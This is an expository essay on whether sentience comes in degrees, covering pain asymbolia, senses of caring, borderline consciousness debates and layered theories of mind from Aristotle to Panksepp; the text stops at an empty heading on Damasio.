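# Sentience in degrees: perceiving, feeling, and whether caring about one's states requires cognition

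## What it means to perceive, to feel and to care

Sentience is the capacity for feelings that are good or bad for the one who has them, such as pain, pleasure, thirst and relief. It matters in medicine, in law and above all in ethics, because many people think a being that can suffer has a claim on others that a stone or a car does not. Some philosophers hold that a being either is sentient or is not, while others hold that sentience comes in degrees, or that it builds up in layers, from perceiving through feeling to knowing that one feels.

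In 1937, the clinicians Pötzl and Stengel published the case of a patient with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that follows brain damage. The patient said of a stimulus that most people would find painful, "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me" (in the translation quoted by Griffith and Kind, 2023, in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*). Griffith and Kind distrust reports of this kind, partly because most patients with the condition also have trouble understanding or producing speech. But if the patient described the experience correctly, the patient felt pain without being bothered by it, though the two usually occur together.

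This patient seems to have kept one part of ordinary pain and lost another, which raises the question of whether sentience is a single thing or several. The case also raises the question of whether caring about what one feels requires thought. "It doesn't bother me" sounds like a judgment about an experience. If being bothered always involves such a judgment, a newborn baby or a fish might have strong sensations and not mind them at all, but if it is something simpler, the baby and the fish may mind as much as anyone.

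### Responding, perceiving, feeling and knowing

In everyday speech, "feeling" can mean at least four different things. The simplest is responsiveness to a stimulus. A plant's roots grow towards water and a thermostat turns on the heating, but as far as anyone can tell, neither experiences anything. Nociception, the nervous system's detection of damaging or potentially damaging stimuli, is also a form of responsiveness. It usually leads to pain, but it can occur without it. A spinal reflex can pull a hand off a hot pan before the person feels pain, and the receptors of a patient under general anaesthetic still respond to the scalpel.

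Conscious perception adds experience. A being is conscious if it has any subjective experience at all, so that there is something it is like to be that being. It consciously perceives a light or a smell when the light or smell is part of that experience. Much of a conscious creature's processing of stimuli is never experienced. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) notes in *The Edge of Sentience* that people do not feel the retina registering light too dim to see, or the tiny adjustments of grip with which they hold a cup.

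Valence is the positive or negative character of an experience, and an experience that has it is a feeling in the sense that matters for sentience. Perceiving and feeling can each occur without the other. Perceiving takes in the outside world through the senses, and much of what it takes in leaves the perceiver indifferent, as the grey of a pavement usually does. Feeling, at least in principle, needs no senses. A mind without a body, if such a thing could exist, would have no eyes or ears but could still be wretched, and some amputees feel pain in a limb they no longer have. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka speculate, as Birch reports, that the earliest nerve nets produced a contentless experience rather like static on a television screen. An animal with only that experience would be conscious, but it would not be sentient unless the static felt good or bad to it.

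Knowing that one is feeling is different from feeling. A person who thinks "I am in pain" has the pain and also recognises it as pain and as their own. Birch borrows a division from the mid-twentieth-century philosopher Herbert Feigl, who separated sentience (for Feigl, raw experience of any kind) from sapience, which is reflective thought and human-level intelligence, and from selfhood, which is having a unified self that lasts over time. The concept of experience requires neither sapience nor selfhood, since an experience could come and go with no memory of it and no thought about it. But Birch cautions that two concepts can differ even if the things they stand for never occur apart. It may turn out that no creature feels anything without some minimal thought or some minimal self, and definitions cannot settle whether this is so.

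The word "sentience" adds to the confusion because writers use it for different items on this list. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers separates three uses: sensory responsiveness, with or without experience; consciousness of any kind; and affective consciousness, the experience of pleasure, pain and other states with valence. Proof that bees consciously see colours would show that they are sentient in the second sense, but not whether they are sentient in the third. Birch advises against using the word for responsiveness and adopts the sense that requires valence, which is also the usual one in bioethics and animal welfare science.

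### The two components of pain

Pain, the standard example of a feeling, has two components. The sensory component covers where the pain is, how strong it is, what kind it is (burning, stabbing, throbbing) and how it changes over time. The affective component is how unpleasant it is. The two usually rise and fall together, so people seldom notice the difference. But the ache of tired muscles after a long swim can be strong and hardly unpleasant, and a faint toothache can be very unpleasant.

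Birch uses two imaginary drugs to separate perceiving an injury from feeling its awfulness. A drug that removed all information about where the injury is but left the awfulness unchanged would not be considered a good painkiller, whereas one that removed the awfulness but left the patient able to report a sharp sensation in the left knee might be a very good one. Something like awfulness without location seems to occur naturally in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which some people report a sense of impending doom that has no location in the body.

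Affect also varies in arousal, meaning how energised or drowsy a state is. Birch again uses imaginary drugs to show that valence is the dimension that matters ethically. A drug that turned agony into an equally rousing pleasure would transform medicine, but one that made the patient sleepy and left the agony as bad as before would not.

Some clinical evidence suggests that the two components of pain can occur separately in a living brain, which their conceptual difference alone does not prove. *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (Ploner et al., 1999) reports on one man who, after a stroke, felt the unpleasantness without the pain sensation. Asymbolia seems to be the reverse. Murat Aydede, in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, a review of Nikola Grahek's book of the same title, gives the usual explanation of asymbolia, which is that the "sensory-discriminative"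 dimension is more or less intact and the "motivational-affective" dimension does not function. The second label groups unpleasantness with the urge to get away, on the assumption that they belong together. They normally occur together, but whether a pain could be thoroughly unpleasant without moving its owner to do anything is disputed, and the answer depends on what one takes caring to be.

### Three senses of "caring"

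In this report, first-order caring means being moved for or against something in the body or the world without thinking about one's own mental states. A man deep in conversation does this when he shifts his weight off a sore foot.

A woman lies awake after a tooth extraction. She knows the wound is healing well and wants nothing done about it, but she wants the throbbing to stop. Her attitude is second-order caring because its object is one of her own experiences.

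Reflective caring lasts over time and involves judgement or a conception of oneself. For example, a father who puts money aside every month for his daughter's education may feel nothing in particular on the day of the transfer, but he has considered her education important for years. The closest equivalent in Chalmers is a desire based on the judgement that a goal matters, such as his own desire to advance science. Chalmers thinks a being could have such desires without ever feeling pleasure or pain. If he is right, reflective caring is more than a refined version of what the man with the sore foot has, because it could exist in a mind without such feelings.

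Much disagreement about whether caring requires thought comes from switching between these senses. Someone who says that a mouse cannot really care about anything may mean reflective caring. In that sense the claim is plausible, but a burn could still bother the mouse.

Specialists also slide between first-order and second-order caring. People often describe asymbolia as feeling pain without caring about it, and *Pain suffering and the self* repeats this description. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that the patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity, which is a first-order object. Griffith and Kind summarise his position as a loss of the ability to care about the painfulness of pain, which is second-order. The same patients may lack both abilities, but the two claims have different consequences for creatures that have bodies to protect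 and no thoughts about their own experiences.

Theories of unpleasantness divide along the same line. David Bain (2014), in *Pains that Don't Hurt*, compares two of them. On the first, which he takes from George Pitcher, being in unpleasant pain means having an experience that represents bodily damage and wanting that experience to stop, so every pain that hurts involves second-order caring. Bain's own view requires no such desire, because the experience itself represents the damage as bad, and the only concern involved is for the body.

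Whether some lobotomy patients care about pain depends on which sense of caring is meant. After having the operation for chronic pain, they said they no longer minded it, yet, as Bain notes, they still winced at fresh pains and drew back from them. They plainly do care in the first-order sense, but Aydede suggests that they seem to have lost a more complex and "perhaps even second-order" attitude to pain. Anyone who cites these patients to show that suffering requires thought has to say whether first-order caring or the more complex attitude counts as suffering.

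### Three meanings of "graded"

The claim that sentience is graded is just as slippery.

Saying that sentience comes in degrees can mean that it has borderline cases, in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that a being is sentient. This is different from not knowing the answer. Nobody knows for certain what a crab feels when a cook drops it into boiling water, but there may still be a definite answer. In a borderline case, even someone who knew everything about the animal would find no fact that settled whether it was sentient.

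Saying that sentience comes in degrees can mean that it exists in greater or smaller amounts. Chalmers imagines people whose pleasures and pains are all very faint, and notes that actual people already differ a good deal in their range of joy and suffering. The people he imagines are definitely sentient, but to a lesser degree.

It can also mean that sentience consists of several capacities, so that a being may have only some of them. Birch offers sharks as a possible example. Limited evidence suggests that they have damage receptors only in the head, and he speculates that a serious wound might feel to a shark as sepsis feels to a human, very bad but not located anywhere in particular. Such an animal would have the affective side of pain without most of the sensory side.

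Something can have borderline cases, amounts or parts without having the other two. Being alive has borderline cases but no amounts. A virus is arguably neither definitely alive nor definitely lifeless, but a dog is not more alive than a daisy. Money in a bank account comes in amounts but has no borderline cases, since the balance is either zero or it is not. A driving licence has parts, since it may cover cars but not motorcycles. A driver either holds a category or does not, and no driver holds it more than another.

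Sentience could follow any of these patterns. There might be a few weeks in a fetus's growth when there is no fact of the matter about whether it feels anything, after which it feels as fully as it ever will. Or feeling might begin at a definite instant, as one faint discomfort, and grow stronger for years. Or two animals might both definitely feel, and equally strongly, but one has pains in particular places while the other has only distress. The gradual growth of a brain is weak evidence for borderline cases of feeling, because it is equally compatible with feeling that starts suddenly and then slowly strengthens.

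The 1937 patient's case supports, at most, the idea that sentience has parts, and even that depends on how one reads the report. If the pain had completely lost its unpleasantness, a part of sentience was missing. But the philosopher Park, whose view Griffith and Kind mention, thinks that asymbolic patients still find their pain unpleasant, though drastically less so than other people do. On that view, the patient still had this part of sentience, but less of it.

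### Moral status and Bentham's question

These distinctions matter partly because moral status depends on them. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. The status is full if the being matters as much as a typical human does, and partial if it matters less. On what Chalmers calls a standard view, humans have full status, dogs have partial status and cups have none. Things without moral status can still matter indirectly. Wrecking a neighbour's car wrongs the neighbour, and felling a forest may wrong the creatures that depend on it, whether or not the forest itself has moral status.

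Discussions of moral status often start from a question that Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism, asked in 1789: "Can they suffer?" Sentientism, the view that all and only sentient beings have moral status, grew from this question. The animal rights activist Richard Ryder introduced the word, but Chalmers points out that Ryder wavers over its meaning, because he treats "conscious" and "sentient" as equivalent and then describes pain and pleasure as the two poles of consciousness. The word therefore covers both a broader view, that every conscious being has moral status, and a narrower one, held by Bentham and the contemporary philosopher Peter Singer, that a being needs feelings with valence to have it. Chalmers sympathises with the broader view and rejects the narrower one.

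The phrase "all and only" also combines two claims. Someone can agree that every being that suffers has moral status and still suspect that some beings that never suffer have it too.

Bentham's question also leaves suffering undefined. If suffering only requires a feeling that is bad for the one who has it, then a newborn can suffer, and perhaps a bee can too. If the being must also mind the feeling, in the second-order sense in which the woman with the sore jaw minds the throbbing, far fewer beings may be able to suffer. Answering "yes" still leaves open how strong a being's moral claim is. A sentientist can hold that all sentient beings matter equally, or that a being matters more the more it is able to feel.

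## Whether sentience can come in degrees

Philosophers who disagree about borderline cases mostly argue about consciousness, meaning any experience at all. Their dispute also bears on sentience, because a being with no experience has no good or bad feelings. If there is no fact of the matter about whether a snail has any experience, it cannot be definitely true that the snail suffers.

### The argument from gradual change

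The main argument for borderline cases starts from how slowly nervous systems take shape:

1. Nervous systems changed by small steps, both over evolution and in the growth of each embryo.
2. The earliest stages, such as a single-celled ancestor or a fertilised egg, had no experience, and an adult human definitely has it.
3. Whether a creature has experience depends on how its body and brain are organised.
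4. No single small change in that organisation looks able to switch experience on.
5. So some of the stages in between were borderline cases of experience.

Few people dispute the biology in step 1. Panpsychists, who think that everything is conscious, reject step 2. Dualists, who think that experience is something beyond the physical, can reject step 3. People who accept steps 2 and 3 mostly disagree about step 4, because a small change sometimes has a large effect, as when slightly more cooling turns water into ice.

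In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith tries to show that a gradual history of experience makes sense. He thinks that if the biology changed smoothly while experience appeared suddenly, that would look like dualism. He concedes that the biology might have changed abruptly too, but his own history includes no abrupt change. All living cells sense their surroundings and respond to them, which gives even bacteria a thin version of a point of view. Early nervous systems, on his account, mainly coordinated movement. The polyp *Hydra*, a relative of the jellyfish, has four separate nerve nets, each with its own job. In animals with a left and a right side, neural activity became more integrated, and the animals began to allow for the effects of their own movements on their senses. Even the roundworm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, has some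 circuitry for this, so it distinguishes itself from its surroundings in a basic way. In this history, animals come to have experience without any single moment at which it began. Godfrey-Smith offers much of this as a possible history, and he admits that some of his guesses about early nervous systems may be wrong.

Godfrey-Smith compares experience with life. Biologists now understand life as a cluster of metabolic and reproductive capacities. Viruses have only some of these, though someone who knew little biology might insist that a thing is either alive or not. Experience could be a similar cluster. This does not commit Godfrey-Smith to conscious plants, because a property can come in degrees without being widespread. He points out that height also comes in degrees, and that this does not mean more people are tall.

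Godfrey-Smith calls any creature with felt experience "sentient" and sets aside pleasure and pain, so his history covers only part of what sentience requires.

Gradualism also leaves open when experience began. Godfrey-Smith favours what he calls the transformation view, on which recent abilities such as working memory reshaped a much older kind of experience. On the rival latecomer view, there was no experience until such abilities evolved. Lakhany (2025), in *Evolution & Experience*, defends the latecomer view against him, starting from the premise that an evolutionary explanation of experience has to identify its adaptive role. Godfrey-Smith would resist this premise, since he thinks experience comes with being an animal that senses and acts, and has no particular function. Even if Lakhany is right, there would still be borderline cases, because working memory presumably evolved in small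 steps too. The doubtful cases would then be animals such as early mammals or birds rather than early worms.

### Could there be a sharp line?

Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, reaches the same conclusion without tracing a history. He considers four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line divides conscious beings from the rest, or there are borderline cases. He rejects the first two as highly counterintuitive and adds that they may not avoid the problem. A panpsychist who thinks single electrons are conscious still has to decide which collections of electrons are. Unless every collection of particles counts, however scattered, the panpsychist again has to choose between a sharp line and borderline cases.

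Schwitzgebel's case against a sharp line is that nearly every scientific theory of consciousness bases it on something that comes in degrees. On global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when the brain makes its content widely available to memory, speech, planning and other processes, but the theory doesn't specify exactly how widely. Other theories require flexible learning, attention or the ability to represent oneself, and an animal can have more or less of each. A being is then conscious if it has enough of the relevant feature, and "enough" is vague here, just as it is in "enough hair not to be bald". In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, he applies this reasoning to AI, noting that a system could make information available to some of its processes and not to others.

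Someone who believes in a sharp line can answer that a smooth change in the brain may produce an abrupt change in consciousness, as steady cooling turns water to ice. Schwitzgebel replies that even freezing takes time, so if borderline consciousness is impossible even for an instant, consciousness must have sharper edges than the brain processes that produce it. Freezing also changes many properties together. Ice, unlike water, can hold up a coin or bruise a toe. If experience arrived in this way, many other abilities should change at the same moment, and Schwitzgebel finds no such point in fetal development or across the range of living animals. Waking up does change a great deal at once, but it cannot be the start of experience, because people dream. The sharp-line theorist could say that experience starts abruptly while nothing else changes much, but then experience would seem to make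 very little difference to what a creature does or thinks.

These replies do not show that abrupt transitions never happen, and Schwitzgebel accepts that they may be typical of human brains. Godfrey-Smith also notes a clear gap among living animals, which either have a recognisable nervous system or have none. But he thinks nervous systems evolved slowly, through intermediate forms that have died out. The sharp-line view requires every transition to be abrupt, in every species and every fetus, and the evidence falls far short of supporting that.

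The change from no experience to the least possible experience might instead be sharp but too small to notice, like a bank balance going from nothing to a penny. Schwitzgebel calls this the luminous penny view. He objects that it is hard to find an animal with so little experience. Lizards have complicated eyes, so if a lizard sees anything consciously, it presumably sees more than a single grey dot. Ants and snails also sense too much to be good candidates. Plausible candidates would have to be about as simple as thermostats, and saying that such things have experience is close to panpsychism.

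This objection has less force against feelings than against vision. Suppose some ancient fish had rich conscious sight but no good or bad feelings. The first feeling in its descendants could have been a single faint discomfort, however well they saw. So sentience could have begun abruptly and in a tiny amount, even if conscious vision did not. But some change in the nervous system would have had to produce that discomfort, and if the change was gradual, the original argument applies to it too.

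Schwitzgebel suggests several possible borderline cases without insisting on any of them, including animals of intermediate sophistication (perhaps land snails), fetuses at some stage of development, and people going into or coming out of anaesthesia. People who are wide awake may also have borderline experiences. When an image appears for 200 milliseconds before another image masks it, most participants in an experiment consciously see it. At 30 milliseconds most do not, though the image may still affect their later behaviour. At durations in between, people are often unsure whether they saw anything. They may simply be ignorant of a definite fact about their own experience, or there may be no such fact.

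### The argument that a glimmer is already experience

Many people find the idea of borderline experience absurd. Jonathan Simon's *Vagueness and Zombies* compares asking whether someone is conscious with asking whether a light is on. The light may be bright or dim, but if it shines at all, it is on. Experience can likewise be intense or faint, dreamlike or alert, but someone who has any experience at all is conscious.

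Simon also argues that whenever something is a borderline case of a term, a description of it can show any competent speaker why. A man who is five feet ten is, in some contexts, a borderline case of "tall", and anyone who understands the word can see this from his height. Simon then appeals to philosophical zombies, beings physically identical to conscious humans but without any experience. If zombies are conceivable, then so is a snail that fits a complete physical description of a real snail but has no experience. The description therefore cannot show a competent speaker that the real snail is a borderline case of "conscious". As Schwitzgebel reports the rest of the argument, descriptions of dozing off or of a sound dying away cannot show a borderline case either, since each is compatible with the experience stopping at a definite moment. Simon concludes that "conscious" has no borderline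 cases.

Simon's conclusion depends on both premises, and he recognises that it conflicts with the leading materialist accounts of consciousness. Those accounts use vague terms, so if consciousness is not vague, none of them can be exactly right. He also acknowledges that it is difficult to fit a property with no borderline cases into a natural world that varies gradually. He and Schwitzgebel therefore disagree less than it seems, since both see that a materialist has strong reasons to accept borderline cases. Schwitzgebel accepts them because he starts from the view that consciousness has an ordinary natural basis, but he grants that a reader who finds borderline consciousness impossible could reject that starting point instead.

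Michael Tye is drawn to both arguments. *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), a blog post by Schwitzgebel, recalls that Tye had earlier defended borderline cases of consciousness, though not in detail. In his book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), Tye presents a paradox. If consciousness is physical, it must be vague, but nobody can conceive of a borderline case. The book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the second half by saying that a dim light is "still a definite light". On this view, a snail either is conscious or isn't, and any uncertainty comes from the limits of what humans can find out about it.

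Tye distinguishes consciousness from a more basic property, which he calls consciousness*. He proposes that all matter has this basic property and that it has no borderline cases. An animal is conscious when matter with the property is arranged in the right way, roughly as workspace theories require. But it can be indeterminate whether an animal's brain has the right arrangement, so Tye allows borderline conscious animals even though he defends the intuition that something about experience is sharp. Schwitzgebel objects that Tye adds a new fundamental property to nature merely to satisfy a test of imagination that Tye should have rejected.

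### What failing to imagine a borderline case shows

Schwitzgebel thinks nobody could pass the test of imagination, because people who try to imagine a borderline experience try to imagine what it would be like, and there is nothing it is definitely like. Whatever they do imagine is therefore not a borderline case. They are like someone who looks at a crowd through a filter that shows only definitely bald people and concludes that nobody is borderline bald. Similarly, a schoolchild may find imaginary numbers senseless because nobody can count 3*i* sheep, but the mathematics contains no contradiction.

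Godfrey-Smith thinks language is partly why sentience seems all-or-nothing. People compare it to a light that is either on or off, and the phrase "something it is like" also suggests a choice between something and nothing. He thinks the phrase only gestures at the fact that some beings experience their lives. Other philosophers argue that the ordinary concept of consciousness does not allow degrees. He answers that people have changed their concepts before and can change this one.

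The same answer works against Simon's demand for a description that any competent speaker could recognise. Schwitzgebel suggests that nobody yet fully grasps the concept of consciousness. In 1500, people used the words "gold" and "alive" well without understanding either thing. They might have supposed that gold shaded gradually into lead and that life had a sharp boundary, but in both cases the truth is closer to the opposite. People's ability to recognise a borderline case depends on what they know, so their failure to recognise one is weak evidence that none exists.

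A positive reason to believe in borderline cases has to come from the gradual basis of consciousness, not from the points above. A reader who doubts that consciousness has such a basis can reasonably keep Simon's view. For a reader who accepts it, the gradualist argument is stronger, because the alternative requires a boundary more exact than anything in the brain, and the main evidence for that boundary is that people cannot picture the borderline cases it would exclude. Some philosophers think that even "bald" has an exact cut-off, at a number of hairs nobody can know. They can say the same about consciousness, but then its boundary is no more special than the boundary of baldness.

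There might also be a different kind of borderline case if, as David Papineau thinks, the word "conscious" does not pick out exactly one physical property. In humans, a certain type of brain tissue and a certain way of processing information always occur together. If a silicon machine processed information in the same way without the tissue, there might be no answer to whether the word applied to it. The question would be like asking whether an old word for whale oil covers a petroleum product that looks and burns the same. Schwitzgebel, who discusses Papineau's view, is less sure about this kind of indeterminacy. He thinks "conscious" names one fairly definite property with blurred edges.

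Sentience could have borderline cases even if consciousness had none. Simon allows that it can be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle, since in either case there is definitely an experience. An animal that had only such borderline sensations would be definitely conscious, but it might be neither definitely sentient nor definitely not. Borderline sentience is also easier to imagine than borderline consciousness, because many people have had a pressure or an itch that they could not call either unpleasant or neutral. A critic can still repeat the argument about the light and say that the slightest unpleasantness is already unpleasant.

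### Whether one being can be more conscious than another

Whether consciousness varies in amount is a separate question from whether it has borderline cases. Simon denies that it has borderline cases but accepts that it varies in intensity, as light does. Other philosophers object that "more conscious" makes no sense.

Neuroscientists often speak of levels of consciousness, with coma near the bottom, sedation higher and alert wakefulness at the top. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen (2016), in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?*, call this framework "untenable" because some states do not fit on a single scale. The University of Cambridge's summary of their paper, *Levels of Consciousness / Visual Bandwidth*, lists REM sleep, sleepwalking and vegetative states. A person in REM sleep may have a vivid dream while hardly responding to the room, whereas a sleepwalker can open a door while perhaps experiencing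 very little. It is unclear which state should count as higher. Bayne and colleagues propose several dimensions instead of one scale, and in the interview *On different ways of being conscious*, by Hohwy and Koroma, Hohwy describes the resulting states as modes of consciousness.

They also make the stronger claim that consciousness itself does not come in degrees. To be conscious is to have a subjective point of view, and they compare having one to belonging to the United Nations, where a country cannot be slightly more of a member than its neighbour. Someone who is wide awake may be conscious of more things than someone under mild sedation, but is not "thereby more conscious". Hohwy repeats this in Medical Xpress' *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016), and concludes that doctors treating people with severe brain injuries should ask what a patient is conscious of, such as a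 relative's voice or only meaningless noise, rather than how conscious the patient is.

The case against a single scale of sentience is much stronger than the case against degrees of sentience, and Godfrey-Smith accepts only the first. Biological complexity, for example, comes in degrees but has no single scale. Organisms can be more or less complex in their anatomy, genes or life cycle, but nobody can name the second most complex organism on Earth. Godfrey-Smith also doubts the comparison with the United Nations, because a point of view can be more or less definite.

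Andrew Y. Lee's *Degrees of Consciousness* gives a fuller defence. Lee argues that the best-known objections to degrees fail. He then examines what "more conscious than" means and what conditions a property must meet for variation in it to count as degrees of consciousness. Applying this analysis to existing theories, he finds that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory is true, but that most of them imply it does. Integrated information theory is an obvious example. As Godfrey-Smith describes it, consciousness corresponds to a measure of how integrated a system is, and any value above zero brings a tiny amount of experience. Consciousness on this theory therefore comes in amounts without borderline cases, like the bank account.

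Part of the disagreement is about grammar. Some researchers hold that "conscious", in the sense of having experience, never takes expressions such as "slightly" or "more than". Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, argue that it makes sense to ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others. If they are right, the question is not just a confusion about words, but the answer could still be no. Answering it requires a theory of consciousness.

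Even if consciousness came in amounts, the amount would be a poor measure of sentience. A person lying in a dark, silent room with a migraine perceives very little but may feel terrible, while a birdwatcher may perceive hundreds of details and feel only mild pleasure. So if one animal is more conscious than another because it perceives more, we can't infer which of them can suffer more.

### Five dimensions and two invented animals

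In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) propose comparing species along five dimensions: perceptual richness, evaluative richness, integration at a time, integration across time, and self-consciousness. Perceptual richness concerns how much the senses contribute to experience. Integration at a time concerns how far an animal's experiences belong to a single point of view, and integration across time concerns how far they connect with its past and future. Self-consciousness concerns the animal's awareness of itself.

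Evaluative richness is the dimension closest to sentience, because it concerns the good and bad in experience. An animal with little of it might have only one vague bad feeling, which is either present or absent. An animal with more might feel hunger, cold, fear and relief as different things, each in many strengths. But the first animal's one bad feeling might still be agony. A high score for variety would not show that an animal's life could go very badly for it, because all its feelings might be mild.

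*Dimensions of animal consciousness* defines a species' "consciousness profile" as its position on all five dimensions, and argues that no single scale ranks species from less to more conscious. The following made-up scores, out of ten, for two imaginary animals illustrate why.

| Dimension | Bird | Mammal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perceptual richness | 8 | 4 |
| Evaluative richness | 4 | 7 |
| Integration at a time | 3 | 6 |
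| Integration across time | 7 | 5 |
| Self-consciousness | 4 | 3 |
| Sum with equal weights | 26 | 25 |

The bird scores higher on three dimensions and the mammal on two. With equal weights, the bird leads by one point. If evaluative richness counts double, the mammal leads by 32 points to 30. If evaluative richness has weight *w* and every other dimension has weight 1, the bird's total is 22 + 4*w* and the mammal's is 18 + 7*w*, so the mammal leads whenever *w* is greater than 4/3. The scores do not determine the right weight. Someone who wants to know which animal takes in more of the world has reason to emphasise perception, and someone who worries about suffering has reason to emphasise evaluation.

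Equal weights are not neutral either. If researchers had scored evaluative richness out of twenty, the bird would have scored 8 and the mammal 14, and the mammal would have had the higher total with equal weights. No natural unit of self-consciousness corresponds to one unit of perceptual richness, so the choice of scales affects the result.

Some comparisons do not depend on the weights. A third animal that scored 2 on every dimension would rank below both the bird and the mammal under any positive weights, because it would score lower than either on every dimension. So the framework allows some claims that one species has richer experience than another, but not a complete ranking of species.

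The profiles do not show whether there are borderline cases of consciousness. As Godfrey-Smith points out, an opponent of gradualism can say that all the animals compared are definitely conscious and differ only in how rich their experience is. For sentience, the important boundary is between a score of zero on the evaluative dimension and any score above it. Whether an animal could score zero on this dimension and ten on the other four depends on how independently the dimensions can vary. If one capacity builds on another, as some theories hold, some combinations of scores are impossible.

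## Theories that divide sentience into layers

Some theories arrange the mind's capacities in layers, each of which requires the ones beneath it. Such a theory rules out minds that have a higher layer without the lower ones, but it does not guarantee that the lower layers ever occur alone. Even if a theory allows for feeling without thought about what is felt, only evidence about actual humans and animals can show whether any of them feels this way.

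### Aristotle and Leibniz

In *De Anima*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle uses "soul" for whatever makes a living thing alive. Plants feed, grow and reproduce. Animals also perceive, and humans also reason. Each kind of soul contains the simpler kinds, much as a four-sided figure contains a triangle. He also orders the senses, holding that every animal with sight or hearing has touch, but that many animals have touch without either.

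On Aristotle's account, caring begins with perception. Whatever perceives also has pleasure and pain, and whatever has these has appetite, a desire for what is pleasant. So even an animal with only touch is drawn to its food without needing reason, which is first-order caring. The link between perceiving and enjoying is plausible for touch, through which an animal detects food and injury, but less so for sight. Aristotle does not have to defend it for sight alone, because he thinks every animal has touch. Closer To Truth's *Studying the Whole of Consciousness* makes a related point about the English archers at Agincourt, who were tired, hungry, cold and wet. Bodily sensations like theirs are the ones that creatures with feelings are most likely to share, since every living creature has a body to protect.

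G. W. Leibniz separated perception from feeling in two short works of 1714, the *Monadology* and the *Principles of Nature and Grace*. He thought that reality consists of simple, mind-like units, which he named monads, and that all monads have perceptions, meaning inner states that represent the world. Bare perception is like a faint or a dreamless sleep. Sensation requires perceptions that are more distinct and leave a memory, as when a dog sees a stick, remembers the pain of an earlier beating, and runs away. Reflective awareness, or apperception, is knowledge of one's own inner state. Leibniz says that some souls never have it and that no soul has it all the time.

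Leibniz also gives every monad a tendency to pass from one perception to the next, so a kind of striving exists even in the bottom layer, where there is apparently no feeling. The dog also fears the stick, and this fear requires memory but no thought about its own mind.

In the *Principles*, Leibniz equates apperception with consciousness. If he means this strictly, a dog without apperception is not conscious, and its pain is not an experience. Scholars disagree about whether he denied dogs apperception or allowed them a simple form of it. His scheme therefore leaves unclear whether a creature can feel pain without knowing that it does.

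### Sentience, sapience and selfhood

Birch takes from Feigl a division between raw experience, reflective thought and a self that lasts over time. Feigl listed these as three puzzles about mind and body, and they do not have to build on one another in that order. He noted in 1958 that machines could already prove theorems, make forecasts and play games, but he thought raw experience probably required complex organic processes. If he was right, a machine could have some of the abilities that make up sapience without being sentient.

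Birch doubts that experience has to be organic, but he agrees that intelligence and sentience may each exist without the other. A computer emulation of a simple animal's brain might feel things without being intelligent. He also points out that intelligent animals have more ways of showing humans their feelings, which could make feeling seem to increase with intelligence even if it does not.

If feeling can occur without sapience or selfhood, as Birch's definitions allow, a creature could be bothered by something without reflecting on it. Sapience and selfhood would still affect what could bother it. A patient who thinks of herself as lasting over time can dread next week's operation, while a creature whose experience was confined to the present could be bothered only by what was happening to it now. But if the operation hurt, the pain might be just as bad for that creature, even if it forgot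 it at once. Here Birch's division differs from Leibniz's, which makes memory part of sensation.

### Feeling without knowing

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished three kinds of consciousness and linked each to a kind of memory. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a review of a book by the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, sets out these links. Anoetic (non-knowing) consciousness goes with procedural memory, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle. Noetic (knowing) consciousness goes with memory for facts, and autonoetic (self-knowing) consciousness goes with memory for events in one's own life.

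Vandekerckhove, Bulnes and Panksepp (2014), in *The Emergence of Primary Anoetic Consciousness in Episodic Memory*, apply these terms to feeling. In their version, the lowest layer contains hunger, thirst, fear and desire along with simple sights and sounds. Learning then connects these feelings with things in the world, and self-knowledge makes it possible to relive the past and plan for the future. If a dog bit a woman when she was a child, her surge of fear at a bark is anoetic, her knowledge that dogs bite is noetic, and her memory of being bitten is autonoetic.

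Valence is present in the lowest layer, but caring about a particular thing may not be. Vandekerckhove and colleagues describe the lowest feelings as having no explicit object, unlike anger at an insult. A creature with only this layer might feel terrible, but not about anything around it. Hunger and thirst are perhaps exceptions, since they concern the body. On this reading, a creature could care about the state of its body in the lowest layer, but would have to learn before it could care about a particular dog or food. Wanting a feeling to stop, which is second-order caring, seems to require still more, because the creature has to pick out the feeling itself.

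*Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* applies the scheme to mammals, most of which probably have anoetic and noetic consciousness but not autonoetic consciousness. They would feel fear as unpleasant and learn from it without being able to reflect on it.

The evidence that the lowest layer can exist alone is mixed. Electrical stimulation of areas deep below the cortex, the outer part of the brain, works as a reward or punishment for animals. People who receive such stimulation commonly report distinct changes in feeling. But they have all three layers, and reporting a feeling requires knowing about it, so their reports cannot show that anyone has feelings without knowing about them. Vandekerckhove and colleagues also cite animals that lost their cortex soon after birth and children born without most of theirs. These are better test cases because the higher layers are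 largely missing, but neither the animals nor the children can say what they feel.

Their example of hemineglect is weaker still. After damage to the right side of the brain, some patients do not notice things on their left, although their brains continue to process them. Vandekerckhove and colleagues treat this processing as a sign that people can have experiences they are not aware of, but it is equally consistent with the patients not experiencing the neglected things at all.

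They also suggest that the cortex partly regulates and inhibits the older systems beneath it. If so, the lowest layer in an adult human may differ from the same layer in a creature that has only that layer. For example, an adult can sometimes calm a fear by thinking about it, so a creature that could not do this might feel its fear at full intensity.

### Damasio on having a feeling and knowing it

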